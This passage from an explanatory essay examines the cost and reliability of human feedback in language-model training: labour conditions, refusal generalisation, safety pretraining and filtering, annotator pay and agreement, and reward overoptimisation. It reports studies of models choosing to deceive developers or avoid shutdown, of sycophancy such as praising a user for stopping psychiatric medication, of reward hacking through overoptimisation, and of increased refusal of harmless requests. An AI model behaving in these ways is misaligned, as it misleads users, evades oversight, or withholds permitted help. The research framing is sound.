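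### The people who read abusive text

The cost formula in this argument includes the number of judgements and their price, but not the work's effect on the people who do it. A classifier can learn to recognise descriptions of child abuse or torture from examples that, traditionally, someone has had to read and label.

In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled them. The passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide, torture and self-harm, some in graphic detail. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could detect this kind of text in ChatGPT's outputs and help remove it from future training data. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

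Some workers told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting psychological harm, and one had recurring visions after reading a passage about sexual abuse. Sama offered counselling, but the workers said it was inadequate and hard to attend. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

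Targeted prompts and screening let a developer find rare failures with far fewer paid judgements, but they make the work worse because each person reads much more abuse. Someone who reads 200 random outputs a day will see a 1-in-10,000 failure about once every 50 days. If these methods raise the rate to 1 in 10, the same person will see 20 a day.

### Whether refusals carry over to new requests

The main reply to step 4 is that a model doesn't need an example of every failure. If it learns to refuse a few hundred harmful requests, it may refuse thousands of others that weren't in its training examples. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training set, made a model substantially safer.

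Rathi and Radford (2026) offer more evidence of this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models to answer ordinary questions but refuse health questions, a harmless substitute for questions about dangerous biology. The models then refused many new health questions and almost no new ordinary ones. The experiment didn't test how few examples would be enough, and telling health questions from others is easier than recognising every kind of harm.

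Refusal training may not carry over from one kind of harm to another. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on thousands of scenarios in which an AI system chooses between two actions. In each, one action was wrong but tempting, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding being shut down. A base model chose the wrong action 45% of the time. The researchers then trained the model on over two million conversations, including about 150,000 safety examples, and on 270,000 comparisons, including 26,000 about safety. It still chose the wrong action 34% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

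Most of those safety examples were about abuse and dangerous requests, not deception or avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues say this mismatch is why a model that started with a low rate of wrong choices got slightly worse after the same training. The questions were multiple choice, and models may behave differently in real tasks, but the result is what you would expect if safety training mostly taught the kinds of safety its examples covered.

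The reply therefore works well against the strongest version of step 4, that people must find and judge every undesirable output. The single-answer results in Angell and colleagues' table show that refusals carry over to new requests. It works less well for very rare failures. Olmo-3-7B had the lowest rates of the five models, and its developers' released data supplied the 150,000 safety examples that Tice and colleagues used. Even so, about one in six requests eventually got a harmful answer. A few hundred examples may be enough to make refusal the normal response, but making it nearly universal seems to take much more.

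### Using preferences during pretraining

Another reply is that developers should keep the model from learning bad habits in the first place, rather than try to remove them later. Korbak and colleagues built preferences into pretraining. They scored every sentence of the training text with a classifier and put a marker before it to show whether it was acceptable. The model learned to predict the markers along with the text. When they used the model, they started it with the marker for acceptable text.

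With this method, the average toxicity score of a small model's outputs fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a roughly thirteenfold reduction. The model remained about as capable as one with ordinary pretraining, probably because it still learned from all the text. Removing the worst documents also reduced bad outputs a lot, but in two of the three tasks studied it reduced general ability more than any other method tested.

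Using the markers from the start of training worked much better than correcting the model later. When the researchers added them only for the second half of training, or only for the last tenth, the model wrote more toxic text and more personal information such as email addresses. It was also easier to provoke. In the test for personal information, the model trained with markers throughout needed ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to do as badly as the model trained with them only later did after one.

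The comparison is limited to models with 124 million parameters. The same classifier labelled the training text and graded the outputs, so the results don't cover failures it can't recognise. The later corrections used supervised training. The team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining with preferences beats well-executed RLHF.

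Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, extended the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They marked harmful passages, had a language model rewrite others to explain what was wrong with them, and turned the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Together with filtering, these changes reduced the share of attacks that produced harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model also became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests.

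Researchers differ on when to begin safety interventions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found benefits from starting them at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

That 2026 paper measured how often attacks on a model succeeded, whereas Tice and colleagues measured choices in their scenarios. They got most of the benefit by changing only the last tenth of pretraining. Starting late lets a developer try several versions without pretraining the model again each time.

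### Filtering and adding text

Removing text from the pretraining data works fairly well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and the resulting models had much less of this knowledge without getting worse at unrelated tasks. The models also resisted relearning it during further training on 300 million tokens of the removed material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

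*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found a smaller effect. Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model's other abilities showed no significant loss.

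Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless test case. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The advantage of removing tokens grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

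Abusive language is a harder case, because filtering it out of the training data can make a model more difficult to correct later. Li and colleagues applied DPO to their models and retested them on prompts that provoke abuse. The abuse score fell only from 31 to 30 for the model trained on cleaned text, but from 46 to 13 for the model trained on 10% 4chan posts. The second model had apparently formed a clearer internal concept of abuse that later training could act on. Adding 4chan text beyond about 10% did not help further.

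This seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, whose token-filtered models refused new health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model. They attribute the different results to what the model has to recognise. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary can refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar words. Abuse mostly uses ordinary words, so a model needs to have seen them used abusively to recognise it.

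To change a model's behaviour, adding good examples can work better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues removed most discussion of AI from one model's pretraining text, and its rate of wrong choices fell from 45% to 31%. For another model, they kept all the text and added documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems make the right choice in difficult situations. This model's rate fell to 9%, and was still 9% after post-training. On questions whose scenarios the new documents didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 6%. The added documents and the test both described AI systems facing similar dilemmas, so the effect on behaviour in real tasks may be smaller.

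### Whose labels these methods use

Someone or something still has to decide which text is bad. The source of those decisions varies a great deal.

| Work | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | For toxicity, a classifier trained on online comments that people had rated |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Experts for biology documents and a language model for general text |
| Maini and colleagues | GPT-4, which labelled 10,000 examples |
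| Rathi and Radford | Language models |
| Chen and colleagues | Language models, with staff checking some of the flagged documents |
| Tice and colleagues | A keyword list for filtering, and language models to write the added documents |

These projects still use some human labour, but little compared with the amount of text. Korbak and colleagues used existing ratings of comments to score nearly two million documents. They needed hardly any human judgements for their other two tasks, because software can detect email addresses and breaches of a programming style guide.

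Labels from models can be misleading. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. A large model following written instructions classified these examples best. But when the researchers added it to their filter as a second check, the filter no longer reduced the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial examples, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt.

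Filters also miss some harmful text and remove text they should keep. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a filter that missed about a fifth of the toxic pages in a test, even after training on 253,000 web pages labelled by a language model. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several strategies for removing harmful text and found that those based on rules or classifiers consistently removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. People would have to notice a bias like this and decide what to do about it.

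Labels for pretraining text have the major advantage of lasting longer than judgements of a model's outputs. A web page stays the same when the developer trains a new model, so one set of labels can serve many models until the developer's idea of harm changes. This removes much of the repetition in step 4, but only for failures that a developer can prevent by changing the text.

In practice, developers combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic filters that removed sexual content and personal information from the pretraining text. The developers then trained a separate copy of the model with safety examples and reinforcement learning, and combined what that copy had learned with the abilities of their main model.

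## What a human judgement costs and how reliable it is

In 2026, a single human judgement can cost from ten cents to several hundred dollars, depending on who is judging and what they have to read. Step 5 of the argument, that human judgements are expensive, is therefore true only in some cases.

### Building up the price

A developer pays for an evaluator's time, often several times over for the same output:

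price = hourly pay × hours per judgement × (evaluators per item + share rechecked) ÷ share of the fee that reaches evaluators

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) puts the reading for one comparison of Reddit summaries at 304 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes 76 seconds. If the evaluator then thinks for 44 seconds, the judgement takes two minutes. A lawyer comparing two analyses of a contract might need half an hour. The table is based on the assumptions that three evaluators judge each item, a fourth rechecks one item in ten, and an agency keeps a third of the fee.

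| | Reddit summaries | Contract analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $15 | $140 |
| Time | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| One judgement | $0.50 | $70 |
| Three judgements | $1.50 | $210 |
| With rechecking | $1.55 | $217 |
| With the agency's share | $2.33 | $326 |

Published prices for simple comparisons are close to those in the first column. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates $0.67 per judgement, using Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. The estimate excludes the cost of training evaluators and the higher pay of experts. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 (about $0.90) for each pair of answers, but three people judged each pair, so one judgement cost about $0.30. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a comparison took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

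### Where the $1.30 comes from

The earlier calculations used $1.30 a judgement. Banerjee and colleagues derived that price from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), for which Anthropic paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot say harmful things, a practice called red teaming. The crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts and cost at least $60,000, or $1.54 an attempt. Dividing $60,000 by the about 45,000 samples in the public version of the dataset gives $1.33, which Banerjee and colleagues rounded to $1.30.

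The pay rates are consistent with this. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. They could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour.

But each sample is a whole conversation, usually with one to four turns. At every turn, the worker wrote a message, read two replies and chose the more harmful one. In a three-turn conversation, each comparison would cost about 50 cents, including the time spent writing. The earlier estimates, such as $84,000 for the Reddit comparisons, may therefore be two or three times too high for simple work by crowdworkers, though they would be far too low for work that needs a doctor.

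The $60,000 covers only the crowdworkers' pay. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold, which would make it at least about $15 a conversation.

### What experts earn in 2026

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers to help train AI models. Condensed matter physicists could get $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

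Those are the highest rates for particular openings, and most work pays less. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which collects listings from dozens of hiring platforms, gave a median of $50 an hour in early December. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same site, compares platforms by their median advertised rate.

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
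|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some of the gap exists because platforms hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the highest-paying platform for law, medicine and finance offered 12.5 times as much as the lowest-paying. Expert judgement therefore has no standard price, and a developer who pays more may not get a better-qualified evaluator.

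A high hourly rate also doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, paid an average of $110 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). In August, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day each, or a little over an hour's work at the October average.

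The work can also stop suddenly. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) describes a writer it calls Katya, who lost her content marketing work to AI and took a job with Mercor. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager announced its cancellation a few days later.

### Why better models need more expensive evaluators

Almost anyone can tell that a summary mocks its subject, but far fewer people can tell which of two fluent legal analyses has misread a statute. Once a model stops making obvious mistakes, evaluators who can't find the subtler ones will judge something else, such as the tone.

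In a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues, some crowdworkers asked a chatbot how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine. The researchers didn't know whether these workers understood enough chemistry to judge how dangerous the answers were. To a worker who didn't, an answer full of errors might look as alarming as one that worked.

The number of judgements needed also rises as outputs become harder to tell apart. Suppose a developer wants to know, with 95% confidence, which of two versions of a model evaluators prefer. If evaluators choose the better version 73% of the time, about 15 comparisons are enough. If they choose it 55% of the time, the developer needs about 380. If crowdworkers choose it 55% of the time and an expert still chooses it 73% of the time, the expert could cost about 25 times as much per judgement without raising the total bill. With crowdworkers at 50 cents per judgement,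 the developer could pay the expert about $13, well short of the lawyer's $70. The lawyer is worth the money when crowdworkers are close to guessing or consistently prefer the wrong answer.

The tasks have also grown. On Katya's first project, hundreds of people wrote example questions and ideal answers, then a rubric, which is a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. At $45 an hour, the minimum in the advertisement that first led her to Mercor, a three-hour task would cost $135, not counting review. A developer can use one rubric to grade many outputs, so this cost isn't directly comparable with the price of one judgement.

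Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, expects the trend to continue. He argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialist knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor sells that knowledge, so his argument is partly a sales pitch, but the advertised rates show that developers will pay a great deal for some of it. Those rates don't show that every judgement has become more expensive, and comparisons for *Skywork-Reward-V2* still cost less than a dollar each in 2025.

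### How much developers spend

The best figures on spending come from a Mercor financial document that The Information, a US technology publication, obtained and reported on in July 2026. 茄子 (2026) summarised that report for a Chinese technology site in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

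Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. At $110 an hour, that would buy about 3.7 million hours of work in six months, or roughly 3,700 people working full time. Mercor is only one supplier, and its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

In July, Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported that Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. At its average first-half pace, Mercor would earn about $1.2 billion in a year. The $2 billion figure is higher because sales were growing quickly.

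These sums cover more than judging outputs. Contractors also write questions, model answers and rubrics, and build tests for AI agents. Mercor's accounts don't separate this work from comparisons.

### Labelling compared with computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for the final training runs of leading models. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of the usual reply to step 5, which is that even hundreds of millions of dollars are trivial beside the cost of computing.

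The labelling total is the sum of estimated revenues of major suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The computing total is the sum of the reported costs of training leading models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. It covers only the final training run of each model, so it leaves out the cost of building data centres and all the earlier research.

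Counting only the final training runs raises the ratio of labelling to computing costs. Developers run many experiments before the final run, and some of the labelling they buy is for those experiments. If they spent four times as much on earlier computing as on the final runs, labelling would come to about 60% of the total computing bill, compared with 310% of the cost of the final runs alone. The suppliers' revenue may also include work for customers whose models aren't in the computing total. Some of that revenue is also the suppliers' margin. If a third of it never reached the workers, as at Mercor, their pay would be about twice the cost of the final runs.

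Other omissions lower the ratio. The revenue of the big labelling companies doesn't include what developers spend on evaluators they employ directly, on smaller suppliers, or on their own researchers' time writing instructions and checking answers. So 3.1 could be too high or too low as a comparison of total spending on people with total spending on computing, though leaving out research computing is probably the largest distortion.

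Zhu and Kang also calculate that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The whole labelling market is unlikely to have grown by a factor of 88. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and if the market total was $1 billion to $2 billion that year, such growth would mean it was only $11 million to $23 million in 2023. Zhu and Kang attribute most of the increase to Mercor, which reportedly went from $1 million to $100 million in annualised revenue at record speed, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

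The two case studies depend heavily on an assumed price of $100 per example. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 examples and $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning. At $100 each, human labelling would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of computing. Labelling those examples would have cost $60,000, about 167 times as much as the computing.

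Zhu and Kang point out that labelling would still cost more than computing in both cases if their price per example were ten times too high. At $1.30 an example, though, the MiniMax-M1 data would cost $182,000, about a third as much as the computing. That price is too low for a difficult problem with a checked answer, and $100 is plausible if an expert spends an hour on each. But the $14 million estimate assumes that people are commissioned to produce the examples, and MiniMax may have paid much less by selecting existing problems or using another model's answers.

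Step 5 therefore holds for expert work and for any developer with a small computing budget. Human data is a substantial expense for the largest companies, but Zhu and Kang's estimate doesn't show that they spend more on it than on computing.

### How often evaluators agree

A judgement is worth paying for only if it is reliable, and one sign of reliability is that a second evaluator would make the same choice. Two members of Banerjee's team judged the same 50 pairs of answers to general requests and the same 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80% of the answer pairs and 60% of the summary pairs. With only 50 pairs, the figure for summaries could easily be off by 14 percentage points, but it is close to the 63% agreement that Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 for their own data on helpfulness.

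Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, so researchers often use a measure called kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the two people judging summaries, kappa was 0.21. Ganguli and colleagues had three people review each of 1,000 red-teaming conversations and rate how successful the attack was. When the original attacker's rating was included, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure.

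Agreement also gives a rough idea of how often one evaluator is right. Suppose each pair has a better answer, and each evaluator independently finds it with probability q. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 63% corresponds to a q of about 75%, so on these assumptions about one judgement in four is wrong. Training can tolerate many such errors if they are random, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons and the errors partly cancel.

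### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Better-qualified evaluators don't necessarily agree more with each other. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the severity of possible harm.

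The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. The values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor.

Raters disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects. On average, ratings differed from their mean by about 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

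Much of the disagreement followed a consistent pattern. One of the eight qualities rated was whether the model made its limitations clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required the model to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the model didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

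Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences come from incompatible views of good care, and that hiring more evaluators won't resolve them. The statistics support only part of this. The reliability of an average of k ratings is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

where ICC is the intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist. For the severity of harm, it was 0.19 for one and 0.41 for the average of three. By the same formula, it would be about 0.70 for ten, which counts as good. A developer could therefore buy a stable average. Their better point is that this average might not match the judgement of any actual psychiatrist.

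The study may also overstate how much disagreement would affect RLHF, because a strict evaluator and a lenient one can still rank responses in the same order. Similar quality among the models' responses would also lower the correlation, because the ratings would have few real differences to reflect. And three psychiatrists are a tiny sample of the profession. But an evaluator who puts avoiding harm first and one who worries more about driving the user away with a cold reply will sometimes prefer different answers, whether they score the answers or compare them.

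### Rewarding what merely looks good

Evaluators can also agree with each other and still be wrong. According to the article about Katya, chatbots trained on people's ratings became very good at sounding clever but remained unreliable.

A well-studied case is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, for instance by agreeing with a mistaken opinion or dropping a correct answer when the user asks "are you sure?". In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made models more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer, and that larger models did it more. The next year, Sharma and colleagues examined Anthropic's comparisons and found one reason, which was that both the human evaluators and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a convincingly written, flattering answer to a truthful one.

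As with typicality bias, even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect. If evaluators choose the flattering version of an answer 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives that version a reward 0.20 higher. With b = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of the flattering version by e⁴, or about 55. If 10% of a model's answers were flattering before training, 86% would be afterwards, though real training usually doesn't go this far.

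OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, for this reason. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and users soon reported that the model praised trivial messages extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone for stopping prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began reversing the update on 28 April.

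OpenAI later put much of the blame on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Users rate replies about their own ideas and decisions, so they may be easier to flatter than a paid evaluator reading a stranger's conversation. The ratings were free and available in huge numbers, but these casual judgements were less informative than a few careful ones from OpenAI's testers. Some testers had raised concerns before the release, and the company released the update anyway.

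### Which errors more money can fix

If evaluators make mistakes because they are rushed, a developer can pay for more time, and how it pays also matters. Ganguli and colleagues mostly paid by the task, and some workers saved time by reusing a request with different words filled in, asking for an insulting term for one group and then another. The researchers paid reviewers of the conversations at least $20 an hour, because professionals in the field had warned them that quotas add to the stress of reading harmful text.

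If evaluators don't know enough, better-qualified ones can help. If their errors are random, asking several people and taking the majority view works well. Asking more people or enlarging the dataset doesn't help when most evaluators share the same bias. The table shows how often the majority is right when each evaluator is independently right 75% of the time, and when each has a 60% chance of choosing a flattering wrong answer.

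| Evaluators | Random errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 35% |
| 5 | 90% | 32% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

When 101 people share a bias, the developer pays 101 times as much as for one person's judgement and gets an answer that is almost certainly wrong. The answer also looks more reliable, because asking another 101 people would give the same result.

Some shared errors are easy to correct once someone notices them. In 2023, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a program to generate examples in which a model should disagree with a user's false statement. Training on these examples reduced flattery in response to new prompts without hurting the model's general performance. The researchers had to recognise the bias and decide what the model should do instead, but they didn't need to collect more human comparisons.

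The developer also has to settle the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers. Writing either psychiatrist's rule into the instructions would probably raise agreement at almost no extra cost, but higher agreement wouldn't show that the developer had chosen the better rule for someone in distress.

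## How much improvement a given number of judgements buys

A reward model trained on more comparisons can improve a policy further before the reward model's errors start to make the policy worse. But each extra improvement takes more judgements than the last, and old judgements become less useful as the policy changes.

### True reward rises and then falls

Overoptimisation means training against a reward model until its score rises while true quality falls. Studying it with people would be very expensive, because they would have to judge the outputs again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on those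 labels. They could then optimise outputs against a small model and check the true reward at any point.

They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. For both methods, they measured how far the outputs had moved from the reference model as

d = √KL(p ‖ p₀)

In best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

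KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If the reference model has a true reward of zero, the true reward R closely follows these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

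With best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the improvement is gone. With reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and two invented values of β, where the lower value represents a better reward model.

| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | True reward, β = 0.25 | True reward, β = 0.20 |
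|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.38 | 1.02 |

The better reward model's peak is higher and comes later. A developer who kept the best of 10,000 samples would lose almost a fifth of the possible improvement with the worse model and almost nothing with the better one.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation produces outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all of its training comparisons, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If its score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, outputs that score two points higher are one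 point better on average, so optimisation is half as effective as it looks but never does harm.

The reward model's score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so a developer needs some fresh judgements to know when to stop. Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

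### How more comparisons move the peak

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. Above 2,000, more comparisons gave a higher true reward and less overoptimisation, though they found no simple formula for the effect.

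Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and gives no information about any others. The best a developer can do is therefore to find the best of those 2M, and the highest of many normal draws grows extremely slowly with their number. They prove that

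improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer has stopped optimising too early to use all the information in the comparisons. If K is much larger, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. K should therefore grow roughly in line with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons allow an extra 2.3 units of divergence, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about ten times as many samples.

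To test this, the researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then found the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with each small model. For the smallest, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%, which rules out a constant gain per comparison. The same slow growth appeared when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

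If the improvement is proportional to √log M, and a simple judgement costs 50 cents, the returns look like this.

| Comparisons | Cost | Improvement relative to 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $500 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | $5,000 | 1.15 |
| 100,000 | $50,000 | 1.29 |
| 1 million | $500,000 | 1.41 |

These ratios are a rough guide, because they assume that every response is relevant to every prompt. If only one response in 100 is relevant to a given prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the improvement instead of raising it by 41%. Aouad and colleagues also didn't use human judgements or train a policy by reinforcement learning. Still, their result helps explain why a project with 60,000 comparisons and one with several times as many can produce models of similar quality.

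### Judgements and prompts are different kinds of data

*Does RLHF Scale?* is sometimes cited as evidence that RLHF gains little from more data. In it, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. Scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward model's score kept rising. Larger policies also gained less. With the same reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks was 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters and 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

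The extra data in this experiment was prompts for the policy to answer, which required no human judgements. A policy that levels off may have learned all it can from a fixed reward model, and more prompts won't correct that model's mistakes. Hou and colleagues found that the reward model kept improving when they gave it more labelled examples, and that new questions helped more than new solutions to the same questions. These examples were maths problems with known answers, so the result may not apply to matters of taste.

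*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 50%, and attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts. By contrast, *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate as developers added comparisons. A developer whose policy has stopped improving may therefore gain more from buying more judgements than from collecting more prompts.

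### Why a few kilobytes can steer a large model

Each comparison carries at most one bit, so 20,000 comparisons carry at most 2.5 kilobytes, about a page of plain text. The useful amount is smaller because evaluators make mistakes. If each evaluator is right 75% of the time, a comparison carries at most 0.19 bits about which output is better, and 20,000 comparisons carry at most about 470 bytes. In contrast, a single token of pretraining text can carry up to 16 bits.

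The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers an explanation, which its author calls speculative. Pretraining supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning, but most of them are about predicting words that have little to do with any particular task, while every bit in reinforcement learning is about whether the model did what the developer wanted. Reinforcement learning also needs fewer bits because a strong base model is already close to good performance and needs only a small change in the right direction. The essay's evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

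This is plausible for comparisons too, because the reward model starts as a pretrained language model. If it already represents a thousand features of a summary, such as its tone and whether it matches the post, then recording whether people like or dislike each one takes only a thousand bits. The experiments on task complexity also support this, since programs of a few kilobytes brought out much of a base model's ability.

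The explanation works less well when the reward is wrong. The essay assumes a perfect reward, but some of the bits in human comparisons reflect a preference for flattery or longer answers, and these bits steer the model just as efficiently. A few kilobytes of comparisons can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and a choice between two polite summaries gives it almost no information about mockery. This is why a small dataset can improve the average output a great deal but barely affect rare failures.

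### Why judgements go stale

Evaluators judge particular outputs, and a policy in training soon stops producing outputs like them. In an extreme case, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) trained a reward model on answers from GPT-4, Llama and other models, then tested it on pairs of answers written by the model to be improved. The reward model agreed with human evaluators 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

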